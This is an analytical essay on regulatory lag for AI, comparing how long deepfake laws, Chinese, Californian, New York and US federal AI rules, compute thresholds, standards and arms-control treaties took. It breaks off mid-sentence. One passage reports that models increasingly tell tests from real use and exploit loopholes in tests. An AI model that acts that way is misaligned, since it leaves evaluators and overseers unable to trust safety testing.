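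Rules based on training compute show how acting early can lead to rule obsolescence. Some governments require extra precautions from developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Developers can now also improve a model's results by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than the drafters expected.

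Waiting makes a technology harder to control, as Collingridge described. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and a small number of models supported applications in healthcare, finance and education. Fixing a fault in one of these models after release can disrupt many services at once. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), other people can copy and modify the model outside the developer's control.

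Waiting is also less attractive with AI than in Collingridge's account, where knowledge improves as a technology spreads. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Evidence also ages quickly. A careful study of one model may appear after its successor, so a government that waits two years may know a great deal about systems that few people still use.

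AI companies already have some of the missing knowledge, such as what data they trained on and what their internal tests found. A government can obtain part of it by requiring disclosure instead of waiting for harm. But companies also have to decide under uncertainty. In 2025 several released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out from their tests that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A legislature would probably have found this evidence too weak to justify a law.

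### Four legal problems instead of one race

Bennett Moses objects to the image of law running after technology. It treats both as things at a measurable stage of progress, and law has no such scale. She argues that technical change causes four different legal problems:

- **A need for new rules.** Railways brought dangers to workers and neighbours that called for special laws.
- **Uncertainty.** When a divorcing couple in Tennessee disputed their frozen embryos, the trial court treated the embryos as children. The state's supreme court later held that they were neither persons nor property.
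- **Over-inclusion or under-inclusion.** American disability law protected workers with an existing impairment, but apparently not those whose genetic tests merely predicted one.
- **Obsolescence.** An 1872 California rule presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. Blood tests undermined the reason for it, and the state changed the rule in 1980.

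The distinction between an uncertain rule and a missing one matters for timing because a court can settle an uncertainty in a single case, while a missing rule may need a statute. "The law is behind on AI" could therefore describe a delay of months or of many years.

Lawmakers often hope to avoid all four problems by drafting technology-neutral law, which names no particular technology. Bennett Moses tests this idea with car brakes. A law that requires anti-lock brakes favours one product. A law that requires cars to stop within a certain distance is fairer, but it would penalise a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. Lawmakers can keep making the goal more general until it becomes a duty to preserve human life. No invention will make that duty obsolete, but a car manufacturer could learn almost nothing from it about what the law requires.

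Other cases show the limits of foresight. In 1800 no legislator could have known that "mother" would become ambiguous once one woman could carry another's genetic child. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 compensated copyright owners for copying onto digital tape, so it did not cover the far larger volume of copying over the internet.

Chander lists three ways to draft for unknown technology. Lawmakers can define a product by its function, let courts judge new uses afterwards, or include future versions, as a US children's privacy law does when its definition of the internet covers "successor protocols". Definitions by function can still fail. California defined autonomous vehicles as those able to drive without a human's active control or monitoring, and Tesla argued that its Autopilot required monitoring and so fell outside the rules. The definition fit Tesla's instructions better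 than it fit the behavior of a Tesla driver in a fatal Florida crash in May 2016. The car's driver-assistance system was on for 37.5 minutes and detected no hands on the wheel for about 37 of them.

Bennett Moses concludes that adaptability has to come from the legal system as a whole. Legislatures should set fairly general goals, expert agencies should write and update the details, and judges should interpret rules according to their purpose. This remedy depends on agencies that can act quickly. She relied partly on the Chevron doctrine, under which American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the US Supreme Court abandoned it in 2024. If agencies are as ossified as Dickinson believes, delegating the details to them does not shorten the lag much.

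### Law that applies from the first day

Some critics doubt that the law lags much behind technology. Dickinson argues that general law on negligence, defective products, contract, fraud and consumer protection covers new technology when it appears. European data protection law similarly applies to the processing of personal data, whatever software is used.

Defamation is his best example. Liability depends on whether somebody was at fault in publishing a false and damaging statement, whether or not a person composed the words. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a telephone directory that had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, a developer could be liable when its chatbot falsely says that someone went to prison for bribery, as ChatGPT did about the Australian mayor Brian Hood. The developer would be liable if a defective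 design caused the statement, or if it learned of the error and kept publishing it. Victims of such harms can sue immediately, so the delay in passing a new statute hardly matters.

But a law can apply to a new technology from the first day and still be a bad one. Bennett Moses describes how American courts applied old rules on masters and servants to the railways. A Massachusetts court held in 1842 that workers bore the risk of injury, partly because they were best placed to prevent accidents. Air brakes and automatic couplers later made the companies far more able to prevent accidents, but the companies had little legal reason to fit them, and only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in 1890 had train brakes. Congress required safety equipment in 1893, half a century after the ruling. Dickinson's own history of lifts includes a similar case from 1895, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court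 upheld the dismissal of a claim against a lift manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it.

Liability also requires a victim who knows about the harm, a defendant the victim can identify and a causal link a court will accept. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have weak incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. With AI, responsibility is often divided among the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the user. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) considers courts the best institution for assigning responsibility after an AI system causes harm. He warns, however, that regulation after the fact may be ineffective for systems that act autonomously, particularly if the risk is catastrophic. Courts also cannot make a company pay more for a disaster than the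 company is worth.

Another objection is that law and technology do not develop separately. *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) traces part of the worry to technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. The delivery robots are a counterexample. A Wisconsin legislator reportedly chose a limit of 80 pounds by doubling the weight of Starship's robot. The limit excluded Marble, a competitor whose robots were heavier. Engineers who want to sell in Wisconsin now have a reason to build lighter robots. The law shaped the product before it was common, although it favoured Starship, which had lobbied for it.

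This is a good reason to doubt that lags are inevitable, but it does not apply as easily to the most capable AI. A delivery robot needs permission to use a public pavement, whereas in most countries a developer can train an AI model without any comparable permission, so lawmakers have fewer natural opportunities to influence its design.

### The case for waiting

Supporters of "permissionless innovation" believe people should be free to try new technologies unless there is a strong reason to stop them. Many accept that law is slow and think this is often a good thing. Adam Thierer, a leading advocate, writes in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018) that the pacing problem is becoming "the great equalizer" because it forces governments to rethink how they regulate. In an article on risks such as those to privacy and cybersecurity, he favors resilience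 over attempts at control, where resilience means the ability to cope with and recover from harm.

Dickinson gives the most developed case for delay. He starts from Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among millions of people and often unspoken. He doubts that legislators can weigh the costs and benefits of AI tools only a few years old, since experts have studied alcohol for a century and still disagree about moderate drinking. Legislators also must rely on the industry for advice, which lets large companies shape the rules. When Mississippi required social media platforms to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state. Bad rules are also hard to repeal and can last for decades.

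Gervais (2010), in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, adds that the less developed a technology is, the greater the risk that regulation will fail. A rule may interrupt a series of developments whose benefits nobody could foresee. These arguments share Marchant's premise that legislatures and agencies adapt badly, but Marchant concludes that they need to reform, while Dickinson concludes that they should usually leave new technology alone.

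Delay is right in some cases. A rule written during a panic may do nothing useful, like the 1901 Minnesota statute that required licensed lift attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Waiting can also make a problem cheaper to solve. McGinnis imagines plants that remove large amounts of carbon from the air, which would weaken the case for strict emission limits today. But he also sees that early limits in one country might encourage cheap clean technology that other countries would adopt without a treaty.

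The case for waiting is weak when harm is permanent, because it assumes that mistakes can be fixed later. Chander quotes Jonathan Zittrain's description of the "procrastination principle", which assumes "that most problems confronting a network can be solved later or by others". Waiting also exposes people to risks they never agreed to take. Tesla described Autopilot as a "beta" product, meaning one still being tested. Its customers could accept that risk, but cyclists and other drivers on the same roads had no say. Dotson (2015) makes a broader democratic objection in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, treating permissionless innovation as a barrier to public influence over technology.

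Advocates of delay can reply that bad rules also do permanent damage. Repealing a rule cannot help a patient who died because it held back a medicine. So the fact that a harm is irreversible does not settle the question. It matters more whether society can still correct its course after the mistake. Voters and legislators can recognise a bad rule and, with difficulty, remove it, but they may have no such chance after a catastrophe. Dickinson's leading examples, libel and car crashes, are harms that occur one at a time and leave plenty of opportunity to learn. Even Gervais, who wants less regulation of unformed technologies, considers the precautionary principle the best framework for deciding when to regulate them. That principle allows action against serious risks before the evidence is complete.

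### When the claim holds for AI

The claim that law lags dangerously behind is too broad for AI as a whole, but it is strong for an AI risk that meets these conditions:

- Existing law does not reach the harm, because the harm is diffuse, delayed, hard to trace or too large for anyone to compensate.
- Nobody can undo the harm, or recall the system, once clear evidence appears.
- Systems change so much while lawmakers prepare a rule that its definitions no longer fit.
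- No regulator already has powers that it could use in the meantime.

A chatbot's false statement about a named person fails nearly all of these tests, since the victim can sue and the developer can correct the system. An openly published model that could help a novice make a biological weapon easily meets the first two, may well meet the third, and meets the fourth in countries where no authority oversees advanced AI. Waiting for a first attack would be a poor way to learn about that risk.

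The loss of jobs to AI lies somewhere in between. Courts offer little to a worker who was never hired because software now does the job, and employment statistics may be slow to show the change. A government that responds several years late can still pay for retraining or income support, but it cannot give people back those years.

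## How long AI laws have taken, case by case

Sexual deepfakes have the most complete legal record of any AI harm, from the first public tools to a first prison sentence. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the tools became popular in 2017. Late that year, Reddit users were putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos, and the DeepNude app was released in June 2019.

Virginia was among the first to respond, extending its law on sharing intimate images without consent to cover falsified images. The change took effect on 1 July 2019, within days of DeepNude's withdrawal. Virginia's lag was almost zero measured from DeepNude, but about 19 months measured from late 2017. At least 45 states now have laws on intimate deepfakes, according to TechSpot's *Ohio man pleads guilty in first case under federal law*.

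Congress took much longer. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The second version, S. 146, was introduced on 16 January 2025 (Tech Policy Press, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). Congress passed it on 28 April and the president signed it on 19 May (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). It became law 123 days after S. 146 was introduced, 11 months after the first version and 71 months after DeepNude.

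The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or forged, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. The criminal ban took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare for the removal rule. On 19 May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal rule and sent several companies warning letters, according to the National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026).

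The first conviction came nearly eleven months after the president signed the Act. James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Melania Trump hails first conviction in US under Take It Down Act*). In September, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported that he would serve 15 years. Most of that sentence probably did not come from the new law. According to TechSpot, the Act's maximum is three years in cases involving minors, and Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child abuse, which were already crimes. Local prosecutors had charged him over similar conduct in January 2025, four months before the Act became law.

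The EU banned the tools themselves within a year of the Grok scandal. It could act that quickly partly because it added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a bill already going through the legislature that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 for other reasons. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies therefore have to obey the ban before they know exactly how the Commission will interpret it. The ban will be even harder to enforce against sites hosted outside the EU.

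The American and European lags are not quite comparable, because the US law punishes people who publish images and the EU law targets the software. An American ban on the software may take longer to settle. Minnesota passed one, and xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block it in July 2026. Masnick (2026), a technology commentator with no sympathy for such apps, thinks the law is so broadly worded that it is clearly unconstitutional. If he is right, Minnesota's lag has not ended, even though the state has passed a law.

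### China before and after ChatGPT

China has the shortest lag of all the cases, and by one measure its lag is negative. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued rules on "deep synthesis" on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Deep synthesis is the regulator's term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio and video.

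The five days were a coincidence, since the regulator was responding to deepfakes and had published a draft in January 2022. China's final rules came about five years after deepfake tools spread in late 2017, compared with 19 months for Virginia and seven and a half years for Congress.

The regulator published a draft of broader rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the Interim Measures came into force on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. In *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, Neuillé (2025) argues that ChatGPT made the earlier deep synthesis rules inadequate within days, including their vocabulary, since hardly anyone outside Chinese regulatory circles uses the term "deep synthesis".

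That judgement seems too harsh. The deep-synthesis rules already covered software that answers questions in text, and the 2023 measures refer back to them for the labelling of generated images and video. The regulator kept the old rules and added to them. The assumption that such services would remain a niche did go out of date, but it was a reasonable mistake to make in November 2022.

China was fast partly because a regulator could write the rules without a vote in a legislature, and could build on rules for recommendation algorithms that had applied since March 2022. European regulators were also quick when they had existing powers. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law from 2018 to block ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its release. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after making changes.

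China's Interim Measures apply to services for the public and exempt research and development that does not reach the public. The lag of eight and a half months therefore applies to consumer chatbots, and it is weak evidence of how fast China would control a dangerous model that a laboratory did not release.

### California and New York

California needed two attempts to pass a law on the most capable models. In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for the ability to cause mass casualties and to be able to shut them down. It would also have made developers legally liable for catastrophes they had failed to guard against. The legislature passed the bill that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing in part that a rule based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller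 models that were just as dangerous.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they reported in June 2025. Meanwhile, Wiener had introduced SB 53, at first mainly a bill to protect whistleblowers. In July he added duties that drew on the report. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

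California took about 20 months to get from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53. A database that tracks individual bills would list one bill that failed and another that took nine months. It would not record that California spent a year starting again, or that the law it passed is milder than the one it first considered.

New York's RAISE Act is similar in content and has moved at a similar pace. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027, about 22 months after introduction and 49 months after ChatGPT's release.

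SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act each took seven to ten months to get from introduction to the governor's decision. State legislatures work to an annual calendar, so this part of the lag is fairly predictable, and the total time depends more on how many attempts a bill needs. Utah may become another example. Representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports earlier this year and plans to reintroduce it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

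### Congress after four years

By December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Much of Washington's effort had gone into limiting state laws. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The White House released a framework in March 2026, and the FTC sought comment on a policy statement in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

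The FRONTIER Act has come closest of any bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the override. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

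Trahan, the bill's co-author, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. So by November, Trahan thought the bill introduced in July was missing a major subject. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

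H.R. 9925 will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, and any successor will have to be introduced as a new bill. Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, while a Republican remains president. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in several areas but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A bill passed in the summer of 2027 would still come more than four and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

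### What the AGORA archive can and cannot tell

Case histories are a poor guide to how long an ordinary AI provision takes. The best larger sample available is AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analyses 684 federal documents from AGORA, all with major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

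The researchers found that several enacted provisions had taken more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, and the slowest they name took 664 days. By comparison, they note that less than 100 days separated two versions of OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Timing was a side issue in the paper, which is about the risks and industries that federal documents cover. The researchers report no average or median delay, so 664 days should not be taken as typical.

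The three provisions they name are also an odd guide to AI regulation:

- a hydrology research fellowship at the National Weather Service, in a law on flood forecasting, which mentions AI as a possible research priority (664 days);
- an AI training programme for federal procurement staff (445 days);
- a section of a law against human trafficking that deals with changes to government systems and processes (435 days).

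None of them puts a duty on an AI developer. They show how long Congress can take over minor, uncontroversial matters, which is some reason to expect contested ones to take longer.

The measure also has a maximum, because a Congress lasts two years and its unfinished bills lapse. No bill can take much more than 730 days from introduction to enactment, and the slowest case took 91% of that time. A proposal that needed three Congresses to pass would appear in the data as two failed bills and one that passed fairly quickly.

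Even a median time to enactment would mostly reflect the schedule of the annual defence act. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 came from the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so a provision that gets into it becomes law by about the end of the year, whatever its merits. Provisions in the same act also share the same dates, so these 111 amount to only a handful of independent observations.

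Dates of introduction can mislead too. The defence act for fiscal 2025 passed as H.R. 5009, which began in 2023 as a wildlife conservation bill. Congress often replaces the text of an old bill to save time, so a database that dates each law from when its bill number was introduced would overstate how long Congress deliberated.

### Standards, workplaces and aeroplanes

Technical standards have not been much faster than statutes, though they are supposed to be. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, took four to five years to produce their AI risk-management standard. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, thinks this was far too long, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The standard came out in early 2023, so its drafters must have begun around 2018, before OpenAI released GPT-2.

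American workplace safety standards provide a baseline from outside AI. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. GAO blamed the number of procedural steps, changing priorities and the strict review that such standards face in court. OSHA already existed to write these rules, and doctors and engineers mostly understood the harms they covered.

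*Regulatory lags for New Technology* puts the question more directly. *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]* estimates the gap between the point at which a technology became feasible and the point at which governments regulated it:

- more than five years for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second;
- more than six years for self-driving cars;
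- around thirty years for computer hacking, counting from the telephone hackers of the 1960s to the first serious American police operations around 1990.

These are one person's rough estimates, and each depends on the start and end dates chosen. If the lag for hacking is measured to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, it is nearer twenty years. High-frequency trading was feasible by about 1998, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission published new trading limits 35 days after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The lag is therefore about twelve years if measured from feasibility, or 35 days if measured from the crash.

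The notes conclude that AI could advance for five years or more without meaningful political control. Thirteen years later, this forecast has held up quite well for the US federal government but badly for China, the EU and California, at least if publishing a safety framework counts as meaningful control.

Aviation is the usual example of a technology that was regulated late. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which introduced pilot licences and aircraft certificates, more than 22 years later, in May 1926. But aeroplanes carried few paying passengers for much of that period. The lag is 15 months if measured from February 1925, when Congress opened air mail to private carriers. Industry leaders had asked for federal rules because they thought the public would not trust flying without them.

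The table puts the figures together. Negative numbers mean that the rule came first.

| Rule | Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia deepfake law | Deepfake tools spread, late 2017 | In effect, July 2019 | about 19 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part | DeepNude withdrawn, June 2019 | Signed and in effect, May 2025 | 71 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duties | DeepNude withdrawn, June 2019 | Enforcement begins, May 2026 | 83 |
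| EU nudification ban | DeepNude withdrawn, June 2019 | Applies, December 2026 | 89 |
| China, deep-synthesis rules | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Issued, November 2022 | −5 days |
| China, generative AI measures | ChatGPT, November 2022 | In force, August 2023 | 8.5 |
| California, SB 1047 to SB 53 | SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | SB 53 signed, September 2025 | 20 |
| California, SB 53 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | In effect, January 2026 | 37 |
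| New York, RAISE Act | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Due to apply, January 2027 | 49 |
| US federal law on frontier AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | None by December 2026 | over 48, running |
| Slowest AI provision in Hung and colleagues | Proposed | Enacted | 22 |
| ISO/IEC risk-management standard | Work begins | Published | 48 to 60 |
| US workplace safety standards, average | Work begins | Final standard | over 84 |
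| US aviation law | First flight, December 1903 | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 269 |

AI lawmaking does not look unusually slow compared with these other cases, since most of the lags are shorter than the average for an American workplace standard. That is little reassurance if, as the doubling figures suggest, AI changes far more in 48 months than a workplace chemical does in 84.

### Why averages of these lags mislead

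Averaging the AI rows would not give a reliable typical lag, because some rows have no end date. In five jurisdictions that have written or debated rules for developers of general-purpose AI, counting from ChatGPT's release, rules applied after 8.5 months in China, 32 in the EU and 37 in California. After 48 months, no such rules apply yet in New York or at the US federal level, though New York's are due to apply in January.

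The three finished cases average 26 months. Counting the two unfinished cases at 48 months each, the minimum they can take, raises the average to almost 35. The true average could be much higher, and it rises with every month that Congress doesn't act, while the average of finished cases stays at 26.

Statisticians call such unfinished cases censored, and they have good methods for them, mostly from medical trials in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. The simplest remedy here is to use the median. Three of the five jurisdictions have finished, so the median is 37 months, and nothing Congress does can change it. But the median depends on which jurisdictions are in the sample, and these five are there because they took up the question early. Most countries have no binding rules for the developers of general-purpose models. If the analyst counts every country, more than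 half are still waiting, so there is no median yet.

The same problem is more severe for bills. *From Proposals to Enactment*, a study of AI safety legislation in Congress, uses an "action rate", defined as

action rate = (passed bills + declined bills) / total proposed bills.

*From Proposals to Enactment* reports that Congress either passed or rejected 4.23% of US AI safety bills, so the share that passed cannot be higher than that. An average time to enactment therefore describes fewer than one bill in twenty. State legislatures pass a larger share. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposes many of these bills, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about 12%, became law.

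The choice of laws to study also matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 laws in 14 states from 2023 to 2025 with implications for private developers and users of AI, plus one federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The trade group's count for 2025 alone is nearly five times as large because the group uses a wider definition. Writers on the pacing problem discuss far fewer laws than either, mostly the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and a few others.

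It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Landmark laws are often slow because powerful companies fight them, but some laws become landmarks because a scandal rushed them through. AGORA also makes governments look slower or less active than they are because, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge, it generally leaves out laws of general application, such as the privacy law that Italy used against ChatGPT.

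A law's enactment date is also a poor substitute for its arrival time. In May 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law to prevent discrimination by automated systems, which commentators widely described as the first of its kind in the country. Its duties were to start in February 2026, but the legislature postponed them to June, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC said the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado would rank among the fastest states by enactment date, even though the duties in its 2024 law never took effect.

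### Thresholds that lose their fit

A rule can take effect promptly and then stop working because what it measures no longer reflects the danger. American exchanges were supposed to halt trading if the Dow Jones index fell by 10%. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the index fell by at most 9.16%, so the exchanges did not halt trading, although some individual shares had moved far more sharply. The Securities and Exchange Commission's new limits paused trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

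AI law relies heavily on a similar proxy, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all use 10^26. Training compute is useful to legislators because developers can estimate it before training begins, it is hard to disguise, and it has correlated fairly well with capability. Its defenders regard it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

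A fixed compute threshold becomes less selective as training runs grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold growth, the largest run becomes ten times bigger in about 18 months. A developer that always uses a tenth of the leader's compute therefore crosses any fixed threshold about 18 months after the leader, and one that uses a hundredth crosses it after about three years. At that point, a model just above the threshold uses about 1% of the training compute of the largest model.

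When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, very few models exceeded it, including GPT-4. Epoch AI counted more than 30 by the middle of 2025. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. A regulator that planned to examine a few models a year would have to examine dozens, most of them well behind the frontier.

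SB 53 limits this growth by reserving its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That keeps the number of covered companies small even if the number of models grows rapidly, but it also lets a small company with an extremely capable model avoid most of the law.

The opposite error arises when a model makes up for a smaller training run by using more compute to answer each question, as OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and other models trained to reason at length can do. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that using ten to a hundred times more compute per answer could in some cases replace a tenfold increase in training compute. If so, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 3 × 10^26. Only the second would exceed the American threshold, because none of these laws counts the compute used to answer users.

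R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, was a real example of this problem. Outside estimates put the training compute of its underlying model at around 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU threshold, yet R1 came close to o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 looks stronger in hindsight than it did to many of the bill's supporters, although he later signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold.

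Correcting either of these two errors makes the other worse. If legislators raise the training-compute threshold to exempt models that have fallen behind, they miss more of the small models that reason at length. If they lower it to cover those small models, they also cover many models that nobody needs to worry about. No single threshold can fix both errors, so a rule would need another test alongside it, such as revenue, number of users or capability evaluation results.

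Changing the test takes time as well. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on American legal obstacles to licensing AI models, describes one of the smaller obstacles. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs clearance from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies, and it would need new clearance each time it updated its safety requirements. The paper gives a maximum of 208 days for clearance, though the steps it lists add up to 268. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the largest training run would become 2.4 to 3 times as large during that wait.

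## How long international agreements take

An international agreement has a stage that domestic law lacks. After diplomats agree on a text, each government has to accept it again at home, and a treaty usually binds nobody until enough governments have done so. The time a treaty takes has six parts:

- agenda-setting, when governments decide whether to work towards an agreement at all;
- negotiation, when diplomats write the text;
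- signature, by which a government endorses the text and promises not to defeat its purpose in the meantime;
- ratification, by which a state consents to be bound, often after a vote in parliament;
- entry into force, when enough states have ratified and the treaty starts to bind them;
- working verification, when somebody can check whether the parties comply.

Agenda-setting accounts for most of the recognition lag, and arrival time is usually listed near the end. The stages can overlap, and which one takes longest varies greatly between treaties.

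### Chemical weapons and cluster munitions

Chemical weapons came onto the agenda of the disarmament talks in Geneva in 1968. The negotiators set up a working group on a ban in 1980 and finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992. States began signing it in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 signed within three days.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary supplied that ratification on 31 October 1996, so the convention took effect on 29 April 1997, 51 months after the first signatures. The two countries with the largest stockpiles ratified late, the United States four days before the convention took effect and Russia that November.

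While the Chemical Weapons Convention awaited ratifications, a preparatory commission in The Hague wrote procedures and trained inspectors, and the first inspections took place in June 1997. Verification can therefore start almost immediately after a treaty takes effect if governments fund the preparation beforehand. Disarmament took far longer, and the United States did not finish destroying its declared stockpile until July 2023.

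Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, a study for the Secure World Foundation, describes the convention's timing as "flawless". The technical work was well advanced when the end of the Cold War made both powers willing to disarm. Bennett interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts, studied ten treaties closely, and concluded that most arms-control agreements are "decades in the making". Diplomats usually settle definitions or verification methods years before formal negotiations begin, then wait for a political opening. Bennett chose the ten treaties partly for their success, so the study does not show how often such preparation fails to produce a treaty.

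The treaty on cluster munitions was much quicker. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and unexploded ones go on killing civilians for years. Governments had discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The CCW works by consensus, and in November 2006 its members could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited willing governments to meet elsewhere. In February 2007, 46 of them committed in Oslo to a treaty by the end of 2008. They finished the text in May 2008 and signed it in December, and it entered into force in August 2010, after 30 ratifications.

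Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, point to four differences from the CCW: states agreed on the goal before they began, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. The rules at the final conference in Dublin let a two-thirds majority decide if consensus failed. The conference adopted the text without a vote, but no government could have vetoed it.

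This speed involved trade-offs in membership and verification. The United States, Russia and China did not sign the cluster munitions treaty, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons in their war. The treaty also has no independent inspectors, since each party reports on itself. Wan and colleagues think it has still damaged the reputations of countries that use the weapons. That may be useful for a weapon whose harm grows with the number of users, but it would be much less useful against a danger that a single country outside the treaty could create alone.

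### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

CCW members agreed in November 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, and held their first meeting on them in 2014. The talks went on for years without leading to negotiations. According to The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021), Japan, the United States, Australia, South Korea, India, Russia and Israel opposed negotiating binding rules at the review conference of December 2021.

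The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so any one of its member states could have blocked the talks. Human Rights Watch, in *UN* (2025), lists India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the countries that have most notably used this rule to block proposals for a treaty. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. But the Assembly cannot bind its members to a treaty.

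The CCW holds a review conference only every five years, and the most recent one ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The delegations disagreed about time as well as substance:

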